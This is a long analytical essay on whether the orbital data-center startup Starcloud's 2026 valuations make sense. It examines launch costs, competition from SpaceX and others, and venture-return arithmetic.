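Edge computing could probably help a small Starcloud survive a delay of two or three years. Suppose the company had 50 employees costing $300,000 each and built two satellites a year like Starcloud-2, at $10 million apiece including launch. It would spend $35 million a year, and the money it raised in March would last almost five years without any revenue. At $2,000 per chip-hour, it could cover that spending by selling an eighth of the time on two Starcloud-2 satellites. At $200, still a hundred times the ground price, it could not cover its costs even by selling every hour.

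The larger danger is that Starcloud spends the money on a factory and launch deposits for Starcloud-3 before Starship is ready, or that it can't get its small satellites into orbit. Johnston told TechCrunch, as quoted by The Next Web, that having no SpaceX launches in 2029 "will be challenging for us".

Edge computing alone is very unlikely to justify a $1.1 billion valuation. Even at ten times annual revenue, which is generous for a hardware company, Starcloud would need $110 million a year in revenue from it. Satellite operators could use that money to buy five new satellites a year with their own AI computers on board, at the price in the Loft Orbital contract.

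## How SpaceX, Google and other rivals affect the bet

Starcloud has to win users on Earth to grow large, and several far richer companies are competing for them. SpaceX matters most because Starcloud cannot reach orbit cheaply without it.

| | Satellites proposed | Data center satellites in orbit | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starcloud | 88,000 | One, since November 2025 | Two 8 kW satellites in 2027 |
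| SpaceX | Up to 1 million | None | First launch in late 2027 |
| Google | Clusters of 81, in a 2025 design | None | Demonstration in 2027 |
| Blue Origin | 51,600 | None | Getting its New Glenn rocket flying again |

### SpaceX's plan

At the end of January 2026, SpaceX asked the FCC for permission to launch up to a million data center satellites. Within days it agreed to acquire xAI, which brought it the Grok chatbot and large data centers on the ground. Musk had just told the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI in space was a "no-brainer" and achievable within two to three years, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX’s IPO filing says its orbital data centres may never work*.

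That window runs from January 2028 to January 2029. SpaceX's first data center satellite is due to launch in the last quarter of 2027, with larger numbers in 2028, according to ServerNews' *SpaceX и NVIDIA разрабатывают вариант Vera Rubin NVL72 специально для космоса* (2026). That would leave about 15 months for orbit to become the cheapest place for AI before the window closes, which seems very unlikely.

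SpaceX's AI1 satellite will measure 230 feet from tip to tip and have about as much computing capacity as a Starcloud-3. SpaceX hopes to start mass-producing it as early as the end of 2027, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Starcloud raises $250M to build AI data centers in orbit*.

The FCC approved the constellation, Starmind, on November 25, 2026, as Digital Journal's *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to 1 million orbital data-center satellites* (2026) reported. The license commits SpaceX to very little. Canales (2026), in *Starmind*, writes that the company has until November 2033 to launch its first satellite. It did not have to post a bond, which an operator can forfeit if it fails to build what it promised. The FCC accepted SpaceX's debris plan only for satellites below 600 kilometers, but SpaceX wants to put nearly all of them higher. Canales expects SpaceX to launch a pilot fleet at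 most. He used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that petitioned against the license.

SpaceX says it aims to add 100 GW of computing in orbit every year, which it told investors would take thousands of launches annually. If each launch carried 10 MW, as Starcloud expects for its own satellites, SpaceX would need 10,000 launches a year. Canales counts about 145 Starship launches a year that regulators have approved or cleared so far, enough to add about 1.5 GW a year at 10 MW each.

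SpaceX also warned in its prospectus that its orbital computing projects were at an early stage and "may not achieve commercial viability", according to Reuters. The Next Web contrasted this with Musk's "no-brainer" remark. But American law requires companies to disclose such risks, and disclosure helps protect them from lawsuits, so SpaceX would probably have included a similar warning even if its managers were confident.

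SpaceX's capital expenditure rose to $18.37 billion from $2.83 billion a year earlier, and $15.83 billion of the total went to AI infrastructure, according to Leong (2026), in *NVIDIA Wins Exclusive SpaceX Pact For Space-Based AI Servers*. Nearly all of that AI spending was presumably for data centers on Earth, since AI1 was not yet in production. But it was about 38 times what Starcloud raised in its two 2026 rounds, so SpaceX could easily outspend Starcloud by moving even a small part of this budget to orbit.

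### Google, Blue Origin and smaller rivals

Google treats Project Suncatcher, its plan for clusters of satellites carrying its own AI chips, as research. Google CEO Sundar Pichai said in late 2025 that data centers in space could be normal in about a decade. Google is working with Planet Labs, which operates Earth-imaging satellites, on a demonstration planned for 2027. Starcloud CEO Philip Johnston told Sequoia Capital that paying another company for a demo showed Google was not moving very aggressively.

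He is probably right about the pace, but Google could speed up quickly if the test went well. It has its own chips and users, and enough profit to pay for a constellation without outside investors.

Blue Origin looks more like SpaceX, with a large rocket and its own application for data center satellites. It also plans TeraWave, a separate network of about 5,400 satellites that would carry data for data centers, companies and governments. Its owner, Jeff Bezos, has a longer timeline than Musk. In October 2025 he predicted that gigawatt-scale data centers would be built in orbit within 10 to 20 years. Johnston thinks Blue Origin is working on a reusable upper stage, because it has started hiring heat shield engineers. But he expects any company starting now to need five to ten years to develop one.

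Several startups are also pursuing orbital data centers. Aetherflux, which began with a plan to beam solar power to Earth, has moved into the field and renamed itself Cowboy Space Corporation. Orbital, whose founder came from the scooter business, raised $5 million and plans a demonstration flight with SpaceX in 2027, according to *Orbital raises $5M to build AI data centres in orbit* (Popa, 2026). Starcloud has far more money than Orbital and has already flown a satellite.

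In China, Adaspace and a state-backed laboratory launched 12 computing satellites in May 2025, six months before Starcloud-1. In January 2026, China announced a constellation of 200,000 satellites that would process data in orbit. American cloud companies and military agencies are very unlikely to use Chinese satellites, and few Chinese customers would choose Starcloud. The Chinese projects therefore threaten the space available to Starcloud in orbit more than its sales.

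### Buying from a competitor

Starcloud already depends on SpaceX for launches, and its May 2026 laser contract makes it depend on SpaceX for communications too. Starcloud will put two Starlink mini lasers on each of at least 25 satellites. The lasers can reach a Starlink satellite up to 4,000 kilometers away, and the Starlink network then passes the data to the ground. The companies did not disclose the price, according to ISS Tracker's *Starcloud orders Starlink lasers for orbital data center network*.

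Starcloud expects the first of these lasers to be in orbit by about May 2027. In August it had launches booked for only two satellites. If the other 23 are Starcloud-3s, they would fill less than half of one Starship.

The contract gives Starcloud no special access to Starlink. SpaceX also sells the lasers to the satellite maker Muon Space and to Vast, which is building a space station, according to ISS Tracker's *Starlink mini lasers to link Muon Space satellites for near real-time connectivity*. NASA plans to add the lasers to its Orion spacecraft.

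Starcloud could switch to another relay network. But it can't change the lasers on a satellite already in orbit, so it would need a contract that fixed the relay charges for each satellite's whole life.

Launch is much harder to replace, and Johnston concedes that SpaceX will have lower costs because it owns the rockets. The example below shows how large the difference could be. It assumes that SpaceX charges Starcloud $500 per kilogram, with the same markup as on Falcon 9, so SpaceX's own launch cost is about $100 per kilogram. It also assumes that both companies build satellites at Starcloud's target mass and cost.

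| Cost per kilowatt | Starcloud | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Launch | $7,500 | $1,500 |
| Satellite and launch | $12,500 | $6,500 |
| Chips and other computing hardware | $25,600 | $25,600 |
| Total | $38,100 | $32,100 |

SpaceX would pay 48% less than Starcloud for the satellite and launch, and 16% less once the chips are included. Everything except the chips costs $8,500 to $10,200 per kilowatt on Earth, according to Starcloud's figures. SpaceX's orbital data centers would therefore cost less than data centers on the ground, while Starcloud's would cost more.

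SpaceX could beat Starcloud while still launching its satellites. Even if Starcloud found customers willing to pay well for computing in orbit, SpaceX could take much of the profit by raising the price of the next launch.

### Would SpaceX leave room for a startup?

Johnston argues that Starcloud and SpaceX will sell different things. He told Sequoia Capital that SpaceX would mainly run its own workloads, such as Grok and Tesla's AI. He said it might also offer a cloud service, but as far as he knew it did not intend to let customers install their own chips, which is Starcloud's main offer.

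SpaceX has since become a major supplier of computing to other companies. In May, Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Grok, agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, through May 2029 for capacity in SpaceX's data centers on the ground. A commenter in cachecow's forum thread *SpaceX S-1* quoted the passage from the prospectus. Leong reports that Google also has a hosting agreement with SpaceX. If SpaceX rents out computing on Earth at this scale, it will probably do the same in orbit.

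A commentary on SpaceWar argues that SpaceX would not sign such long contracts for computing on the ground if it believed its own timeline for orbit. But SpaceX had already built data centers, and customers need computing now, so it would make sense to rent out those data centers until 2029 even if computing in orbit were about to become cheaper.

The narrower part of Johnston's claim still holds. SpaceX rents out chips that it owns and plans to launch AI1 with Nvidia's chips already installed, but it has not publicly offered to host chips that others own. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta all design their own AI chips, so they might want a satellite that can carry them. They are also the companies that could most easily pay for their own satellites, and Amazon is already building satellites for its internet network.

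Johnston also points out that SpaceX launches its competitors' satellites. It has done so for Amazon and OneWeb, which compete with Starlink, and he said Starcloud would not exist without the rideshare program. So far, SpaceX has treated Starcloud like any other customer, and it sold Starcloud the lasers almost four months after applying for Starmind.

But SpaceX sold most of those launches when it had Falcon 9s to spare. For Starship, it may have reserved the right to give its own orbital computing priority over "additional U.S. government contracts or third-party customers", according to Basenor's *SpaceX S-1 Filing*, a retailer's blog post and a weak source for such an important clause.

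SpaceX's incentives may matter more than the clause. At $500 per kilogram, Starcloud would pay about $75 million for a Starship launch carrying 10 MW. If SpaceX instead used that launch for its own satellites and earned a tenth of the inference revenue SemiAnalysis estimates, it would take in $100 million a year, or $500 million over five years. After spending $256 million on chips and other computing hardware and $50 million on the satellites, it would have $194 million left before operating costs.

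SpaceX would have to wait years for that money, though, so at a 10% cost of capital it is worth only about $73 million at launch. On these numbers, SpaceX would do about as well by selling the launch to Starcloud, with much less risk. If inference earned twice as much, SpaceX's own satellites would be worth about $450 million, six times what Starcloud would pay for the launch. SpaceX would therefore be least willing to sell a launch when computing was most valuable, unless it had more rockets than it could fill.

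Finally, Johnston argues that hyperscalers will not want to depend on Musk. He expects that once Starship flies often, they will realize they need computing in orbit. They could buy it from SpaceX, build their own satellites or work with whichever independent company is furthest ahead, which he thinks will be Starcloud. He thinks OpenAI, Meta, Google and Microsoft are unlikely to pay SpaceX for orbital computing.

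Google's and Anthropic's hosting agreements make that harder to believe. AI companies short of computing power will evidently buy it from a competitor. They may still want a second supplier to strengthen their bargaining position, and OpenAI, whose chief executive has ridiculed Musk's plans, may want one more than most.

However, Starcloud would be only partly independent of SpaceX. SpaceX would still launch Starcloud's satellites, and Starlink would carry the data. Encryption could stop SpaceX from reading that data, but delays and price rises at SpaceX would affect Starcloud's customers.

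### Nvidia sells to everyone

Starcloud is unlikely to get better chips than its rivals. It is helping Nvidia engineer the Space-1 Vera Rubin module, a processor meant to withstand radiation and cool itself through radiators, but SpaceX has also chosen Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips for AI1.

The larger system that Nvidia unveiled with SpaceX in December, Kyber Galaxy, will fit the computing power of an NVL72, a rack of 72 Nvidia processors, into a compact design that can survive in space. Nvidia intends it as a reference architecture that other space companies can build on. Leong had called the companies' August agreement exclusive, but presumably only SpaceX made an exclusive commitment, since Nvidia is offering the technology to others.

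A standard design would save both Starcloud and its competitors much of the work of protecting and testing chips. A newer startup may soon be able to buy hardware that already reflects the kind of radiation tests Starcloud had to run itself, but it would still have to build a light satellite that could power and cool the chips.

SpaceX may also get its Nvidia hardware into orbit first. It plans to launch in late 2027, about a year before Starcloud hopes to fly its module.

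### What Starcloud has that is hard to copy

Starcloud's clearest lead is in flight experience. The company put an H100 in orbit about two years before SpaceX plans to launch AI1. But that lead could disappear quickly, because one AI1 would have about 25 times the power of a Starcloud-2. SpaceX could be testing a full-size data center satellite while Starcloud was still flying small ones. SpaceX has also built and operated thousands of Starlink satellites, while Starcloud has never built satellites on that scale.

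Starcloud's thermal design might be a longer-lasting advantage. Johnston said the company's core skill is building satellites that get rid of heat and protect chips from radiation. One of its engineers designed the thermal system for Europa Clipper, NASA's largest deep-space probe. Another led thermal engineering for Amazon's satellite network, and others came from SpaceX. That is an impressive team for a company that had 25 employees in August. But the radiator hasn't flown yet, and larger companies can hire good thermal engineers too.

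Some of the design's other savings are easy for rivals to copy. Starcloud-3 will be long and thin, and gravity pulls slightly harder on the end nearer Earth, which helps keep the satellite upright. Johnston said it therefore needs only one reaction wheel, a heavy spinning device that turns a satellite, while most satellites carry at least three. Engineers have used this gravity effect since the 1960s.

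Starcloud's place in the licensing queue has also become less valuable. The FCC is still reviewing other orbital data center proposals and intends to decide on each "expeditiously", according to *SpaceX “Starmind” Constellation* (David, 2026). SpaceX's approval took about ten months, and Canales notes that the FCC rejected petitions from Amazon's satellite business, Viasat and the American Astronomical Society.

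This is encouraging for Starcloud's application. If it gets the same terms as SpaceX, it will have seven years to launch its first satellite and no early deadline to launch 44,000. But equally easy terms would help its rivals. Johnston also said that a company that does not communicate with American ground stations can apply to any country's regulator instead of the FCC.

That leaves Starcloud's willingness to host other companies' chips. SpaceX could offer the same service by selling satellites without processors, and would have a strong incentive to if hosting turned out to be very profitable.

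### Whether SpaceX's entry is good news

Investors seem to have treated SpaceX's plans as good news for Starcloud. In *Starcloud in Talks for $2.2 Billion Valuation as SpaceX Stirs Interest*, Wayt and Hornstein linked the startup's August fundraising to the attention SpaceX had brought to the field.

This makes some sense, since SpaceX knows more than anyone about what Starship will cost. If it is willing to bet heavily on orbital data centers, it probably expects launch to become very cheap. But applying to launch a million satellites risked little. SpaceX was also preparing to sell shares at a target valuation of $1.75 trillion, so it had a reason to promote ambitious plans. Mass production of AI1 would be much stronger evidence, because SpaceX would lose a lot of money if the idea failed.

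Even a successful AI1 would not show that a startup could make money. Starcloud needs Starship launches to become cheap, but they would also help SpaceX build its own constellation. Starcloud would probably do best if SpaceX had more launch capacity than its own satellites needed.

A chip shortage could bring that about. To add 100 GW in orbit in a single year, SpaceX would need more computing hardware than Smith and colleagues expect all American data centers to run in 2030. It would probably run short of chips long before it flew 10,000 Starships a year. SpaceX would then lose little by selling the spare launches to Starcloud, whose customers would bring their own chips.

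A competing rocket would help Starcloud more reliably, because SpaceX would have to lower its prices or lose the business. If Johnston is right that a reusable upper stage takes five to ten years to develop, a serious competitor may not arrive until the 2030s. Stoke Space is already building such a stage and could be ready sooner.

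## What a $1.1 billion price pays for

A venture fund can lose only what it puts into a company, but it can gain many times that amount. A fund that makes twenty equal investments and loses all the money in nineteen still breaks even if the twentieth grows twentyfold. An investor could therefore have expected Starcloud to fail under pressure from a competitor that also launches its satellites, and still have had good reason to buy shares in March. Whether the investment made sense depended on how likely success was and how much a successful Starcloud would be worth.

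### The return a fund needs

Neither Benchmark nor EQT Ventures has published its own estimate, so the figures here are only an illustration. If both parts of the March round had the same share price, $170 million bought about 15.5% of the company. Starcloud will have to sell more shares to pay for its satellites, and each sale shrinks the fraction that earlier investors own, which is called dilution. Suppose later rounds cut the March investors' stake in half, to 7.7%. Then:

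Company value needed = valuation paid × return wanted ÷ fraction of the stake left after dilution

For a tenfold return, Starcloud would have to be worth $1.1 billion × 10 ÷ 0.5, or $22 billion. If investors thought it had a 5% chance of succeeding and would otherwise be worth nothing, they would need success to return twenty times their money to break even on average, which would require a company worth $44 billion. Funds want more than that because their money may be tied up for ten years. To earn an average of 10% a year over that time, they would need Starcloud to be worth about $114 billion if it succeeded.

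These targets are probably a little too high, because a failed startup is often still worth something. Venture investors usually hold preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back from a sale before founders and employees receive anything. Starcloud's terms are not public. If there were also a 30% chance that a larger company would buy Starcloud for its engineers and designs, at a price that only returned the investors' money, the value needed to break even would fall from $44 billion to about $31 billion.

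The March investors also have no obligation to finance the rest of Starcloud's plan. By the time the company needs billions of dollars, they will know much more about Starship's prices and how Starcloud-2's radiator works in orbit, and they can use that evidence to decide whether to add to the stake they already hold.

SpaceX shares are a safer bet on orbital computing than Starcloud's, but they cannot rise nearly as much. At the $1.75 trillion valuation SpaceX sought when it went public, a twentyfold gain would make the company worth $35 trillion, more than the United States produces in a year. A fund that needs one investment to make up for nineteen failures has to invest in a much smaller company.

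### Multiplying the six premises

The investor case has six premises, and small changes in confidence about each one greatly change the chance that all six are true. In the table, every premise has the same chance of being true if the earlier ones hold. The last column is calculated on the assumption that dilution halves an investor's stake and that Starcloud is worth nothing if any premise fails.

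| Chance of each premise | Chance of all six | Company value needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53% | $4.1 billion |
| 80% | 26% | $8.4 billion |
| 70% | 12% | $19 billion |
| 60% | 4.7% | $47 billion |
| 50% | 1.6% | $141 billion |

If an investor gives each premise a 60% chance of being true instead of 80%, Starcloud must become more than five times as valuable to justify the same price.

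Because the six premises affect one another, estimating their chances separately and then multiplying them would be a mistake. Cheap launches would raise the chances of both the third premise, that data centers will cost less in orbit than on Earth, and the fourth, that Starcloud can buy launches at the right price. They may lower the chances of the sixth, that a startup can keep a share of the market, because SpaceX's own satellites would also be more profitable.

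Suppose each of these three premises has a 60% chance of being true. If they are independent, the chance that all three hold is 22%. Now suppose that if Starcloud can get cheap launches, the chance that orbit is cheaper than Earth rises to 90%, but the chance that a startup keeps a profitable share falls to 30%. The chance that all three hold is then 60% × 90% × 30%, or 16%. The two effects partly cancel out, leaving the odds slightly worse than if the premises were independent.

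Starcloud could also succeed even if not all six premises hold, for example as a smaller company that relied on military work. But none of the premises covers whether Starcloud can raise the money to build its constellation.

### What the full constellation would cost

Starcloud wants 88,000 satellites with a combined 20 GW of computing. At 200 kW each, they would supply only 17.6 GW, so the company must expect later versions to be somewhat more powerful. The costs below are based on three-tonne satellites, fifty per Starship, and Johnston's break-even launch price.

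| | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 1,760 Starships × 150 tonnes × $500/kg | $132 billion |
| Satellites without chips | 20 GW × $5 million per megawatt | Up to $100 billion |
| Chips and other computing hardware | 20 GW × $25.6 million per megawatt | $512 billion |

Under the colocation plan, Starcloud's customers would pay for the hardware, whose price is Forethought's estimate. That leaves up to $232 billion for satellites and launch, nearly 1,400 times what Starcloud raised in March. Each satellite lasts about five years, so replacing them would cost around $46 billion a year. If launch fell to $100 per kilogram, the initial cost would still be about $126 billion.

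Starcloud would not need all this money at once. *FCC clears SpaceX to put up to 1 million Starmind data centers* (Riley, 2026) reports that SpaceX's license gives it until 2035 to launch the first tenth of its satellites and until 2040 to launch them all. If the FCC approved Starcloud's pending application with a proportional schedule, Starcloud would have to launch 8,800 satellites, a tenth of its constellation, within about nine years of approval. Launching them at $500 per kilogram would cost $22 billion.

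### What would be left for early shareholders

The March investors do not need Starcloud to build the whole constellation. If launch costs $100 per kilogram, building and launching one Starship load of fifty satellites would cost $65 million. If Starcloud then charged $90 million to host customers' chips on them for five years, which is about what everything except the chips costs on Earth, it would make $25 million per load, or $5 million a year, before staff and other running costs.

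To be worth $22 billion at 20 times its annual profit, a generous multiple for a business with such expensive equipment, Starcloud would need to make a profit of $1.1 billion a year. That would take 220 loads, or 11,000 satellites. At 200 kW per satellite, they would supply 2.2 GW, an eighth of what the full constellation would supply. Building and launching them would cost $14.3 billion. If the launch price were $500 per kilogram, each load would cost $125 million and Starcloud would lose $35 million on it.

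Raising $14.3 billion could easily dilute the early shareholders by more than half. If Starcloud sold new shares to raise the whole amount when the company was worth $5 billion before the raise, the March investors would keep only 26% of their original stake. Even if Starcloud then reached $22 billion, they would make about five times their money instead of ten.

Starcloud could sell fewer shares by reinvesting its income or borrowing. But lenders would want long contracts with reliable customers, and they would need their money back before the satellites burned up. If Starcloud borrowed 70% of the price of each load at 8% and repaid it over five years, interest would take about $11 million of the $25 million profit. The company would then need about 400 loads to earn $1.1 billion a year.

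Johnston would probably answer that these numbers are small compared with the market he expects. He told Sequoia Capital that spending on computing in orbit could approach $1 trillion a year within a decade. In this example, customers would spend $346 million per Starship load, including their chips, and Starcloud would keep $25 million as profit. Starcloud could be worth $22 billion with about 1.5% of a trillion-dollar market, and $44 billion with about 3%. An investor who believes his forecast would see $1.1 billion as a low price. If the market were a tenth as large, Starcloud would need 15% of it for the tenfold return, while competing with SpaceX.

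Funds can also make money before any of this happens. If Starcloud goes public while enthusiasm is high, early investors may be able to sell at a price based on what buyers hope it will earn. A fund that expects this is betting partly on later investors' enthusiasm, which can change much faster than satellite costs.

### The August extension

On August 21, 2026, Starcloud announced that it had raised another $250 million at a post-money valuation of $2.3 billion, bringing its total funding to $450 million. Manhattan West, which had also invested in March, led the extension. Nvidia and Cisco Investments joined as new investors, and Benchmark, EQT and NFX returned. According to StorageNewsletter's copy of the release, the money will go toward manufacturing, engineering work with Nvidia and future launches. Starcloud was setting up production lines for Starcloud-3 in a 100,000-square-foot factory.

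The valuation more than doubled in under five months, but part of the increase was the $250 million of new cash. Without that cash, investors valued the company at $2.05 billion, 86% more than its post-money value in March. If Starcloud issued no other shares in between, the March investors' $170 million stake was worth about $317 million on paper, and their share of the company had fallen from 15.5% to 13.8%.

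The August investors need a much bigger success. Under the same dilution assumptions, the company would have to be worth $46 billion for them to earn a tenfold return, and $92 billion for them to break even on average if the chance of success is 5%.

Starcloud had been seeking a higher valuation almost since it announced the March round. That same day, Axios (2026) reported that the company planned to raise more as soon as the fall and could seek $500 million at a $5 billion valuation. About a month later, Starcloud was telling investors it was in talks to raise at least $200 million at around $2.2 billion, according to The Information. A source confirmed the talks in SpaceNews' *Starcloud seeks more orbital data center funding shortly after unicorn status*. Starcloud raised the money earlier than it had planned in March, but only half as much and at less than half the valuation it had mentioned.

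Very little of the increase can have come from new evidence about the satellites. Starcloud had not launched another one, Starcloud-2 had slipped to 2027, and Starship had not yet reached orbit. But SpaceX had gone public in June, and BNN Bloomberg's *Orbital data center startup Starcloud valued at US$2.3 billion in latest funding* (2026) credited the offering with reviving investors' interest in space, including orbital data centers.

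Starcloud leads other startups in flight experience, and its first satellite had tested chips. But most of the August round's $2.3 billion depended on a lightweight radiator, cheap launches and paying customers, none of which the company had yet. The Next Web nevertheless argued that the round was "not speculative", because Starcloud was further along than most of its rivals.

The price of a private company's shares is also a poor measure of what most investors think. Anyone who believes a public company is overpriced can bet against it by borrowing shares and selling them, which tends to push the price down. Investors have no practical way to do this with Starcloud, so those who doubt its plan stay out and the most optimistic ones set the price. A higher valuation shows that some investors wanted the shares badly, and it gives Starcloud more money to test its plan.

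### When a supplier invests

Nvidia had seen the data from Starcloud-1, but it can make money by selling hardware to the startup even if its Starcloud shares become worthless. Each Starcloud-3 would carry about $5 million of computing hardware. If Nvidia supplied all of it and kept half the price as profit, sales for 20 satellites would earn back a hypothetical $50 million investment.

Those sales would be worth little to Nvidia while chips are scarce, because it could sell the same chips to someone on Earth. Starcloud would become valuable to Nvidia if customers stopped buying chips because they had nowhere to plug them in, so a small investment in orbital computing is a kind of insurance.

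Nvidia's investment therefore suggests that its engineers saw nothing in the flight data that ruled out running its chips in orbit. The investment is little evidence of whether Starcloud will be the company that profits. Nvidia will gain whichever company succeeds, because its platform for SpaceX's Starmind satellites could also go into other companies' spacecraft (Wall, 2026, *The heart of Starmind*).

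Cisco sells networking equipment to data centers and may have similar reasons. The March investors already included a supplier, the company that makes power-management chips. Some of the money may also come back to Nvidia, since Starcloud plans to spend part of the August funding on its joint engineering work with Nvidia. None of this makes the investments improper, but a supplier can accept worse odds than an investor who gains only if the shares rise.

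### What investors paid for similar companies

Starcloud's valuation was not unusual for 2026. Cowboy Space, formerly Aetherflux, raised $275 million at a $2 billion valuation in May, according to Via Satellite's *Aetherflux Rebrands as Cowboy Space, Expanding Plans to In-Orbit Compute and Launch* (2026). It plans to build its own rockets, with upper stages that stay in orbit and serve as data centers. SpaceNews' *Cowboy raises $275 million to build rockets* put Cowboy's total funding at about $365 million. Muon Space, which builds satellites, raised $250 million at a $1.5 billion valuation the day before Starcloud announced its extension, according to Riley's *Muon Space raises $250M at $1.5B valuation to scale up satellite output* (2026).

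| Company and date | Raised in the round | Valuation | Business at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starcloud, March | $170 million | $1.1 billion | One test satellite in orbit |
| Cowboy Space, May | $275 million | $2 billion | Planning its first satellite and its own rocket |
| Muon Space, August | $250 million | $1.5 billion | Building satellites |
| Starcloud, August | $250 million | $2.3 billion | One test satellite in orbit, two more booked |

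Starcloud's March valuation looks low next to Cowboy Space's. Cowboy was valued at almost twice as much in May, although it had not launched a satellite. Cowboy will not depend on SpaceX if its own rocket works, which may explain some of the difference. But developing a rocket is expensive and slow, and Cowboy must finish its rocket before it can sell any computing from the upper stages.

Starcloud's August price looks high next to Muon's. Both companies raised the same amount in the same week, but investors valued Starcloud more than 50% higher. Muon already builds satellites, while Starcloud had no disclosed revenue as of May. Starcloud's investors presumably thought the computing market could become much larger than the satellite market.

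Comparisons like these can show whether Starcloud was expensive relative to other startups, but not whether all of them were overpriced. Money was flowing into the whole industry. The law firm Milbank (2026) lists large financings for Muon, Starcloud and the hypersonic weapons company Castelion on three consecutive days in August, totaling $1.55 billion. If investors base each price on the last one, an early mistake can affect the price of every company in the field.

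### Critics of the investment

In July 2026, after Musk called him a scammer, OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that Musk was pitching "short-term data centres in space" to stock market investors, according to The Nightly. Altman was talking about SpaceX, which had just sold shares to the public partly on the promise of orbital computing, but the same enthusiasm had also helped Starcloud's valuation.

Altman's record suggests that he objects to Musk's timetable more than to the idea. He had considered buying the rocket company Stoke Space to put data centers in orbit, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2026). In January, sources told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that he agreed with Musk about the physics. Gizmodo wondered whether the failed rocket deal or the rivalry with Musk had changed his mind. Either might have made him harsher, but wanting to own part of a technology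 for the 2030s is consistent with objecting when someone sells it as a business for 2028.

That difference in timing matters less to Starcloud's backers than to people who bought SpaceX shares expecting quick results, because a venture fund can wait about ten years. But Starcloud will need to raise money several times before then, and it could struggle to do so if SpaceX disappoints its shareholders.

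Delian Asparouhov of the venture firm Founders Fund said at an event in April that he would be wary of competing directly with SpaceX in orbital data centers, according to SpaceNews' *The opportunity beyond orbital data centers*. He preferred companies that would use computing in orbit for work that SpaceX does not consider central to its business, such as mining ice on the Moon. He said falling launch costs, better technology and opposition to data centers on Earth had made him less sceptical of the sector, and he did not call it overpriced.

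His firm was an early investor in SpaceX and has also backed Crusoe, which plans to sell computing from a Starcloud satellite. His advice is still awkward for Starcloud, because an investor can agree with everything Johnston says about orbital data centers and conclude that SpaceX or one of Starcloud's customers is a better investment.

Other critics think investors did not look hard enough at the engineering. The YouTube channel Real Engineering and the magazine IEEE Spectrum made a video that criticized Starcloud's white paper in detail. West Coast Stat Views' *It really seems like anyone with some renders and a white paper* (2026) used the video to mock how easily such companies raise venture capital. Starcloud can fairly reply that the white paper describes a design from 2024, and that Starcloud-3 is a much smaller and simpler satellite.

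Deutscher reports that Starcloud still envisions a giant structure, a later Starcloud-4 with container-shaped computing modules and a solar array covering 2.5 square miles. An array that size could power about 1.1 GW of computing, by Turyshev's method. Criticism of the giant structure therefore still applies to the company's long-term plans, but the March price makes sense only if Starcloud-3 works first.

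Supporters can also point to a January note from Deutsche Bank, reported by Fortune, that described the obstacles as more about engineering than physics. That is a good argument that a data center in space is possible, but it is less reassuring to an investor, because a satellite that works but weighs 40 kilograms per kilowatt could still lose money on every launch.

A fall in AI spending is the threat Starcloud can do least about. Cleantech Group's *Will the AI Bubble Pop Before Orbital Data Centers Launch?* raises this risk in its title. A crash would leave spare capacity in data centers on Earth, giving customers less reason to try orbit. Starcloud would also find it harder to raise the billions it needs, perhaps just as Starship became cheap enough to use.

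The $250 million Starcloud raised in August would last about seven years if the company stayed small and spent about $35 million a year. To spend that little, it would have to hold back on the Starcloud-3 factory and on deposits for Starship launches, the things investors gave it the money for.
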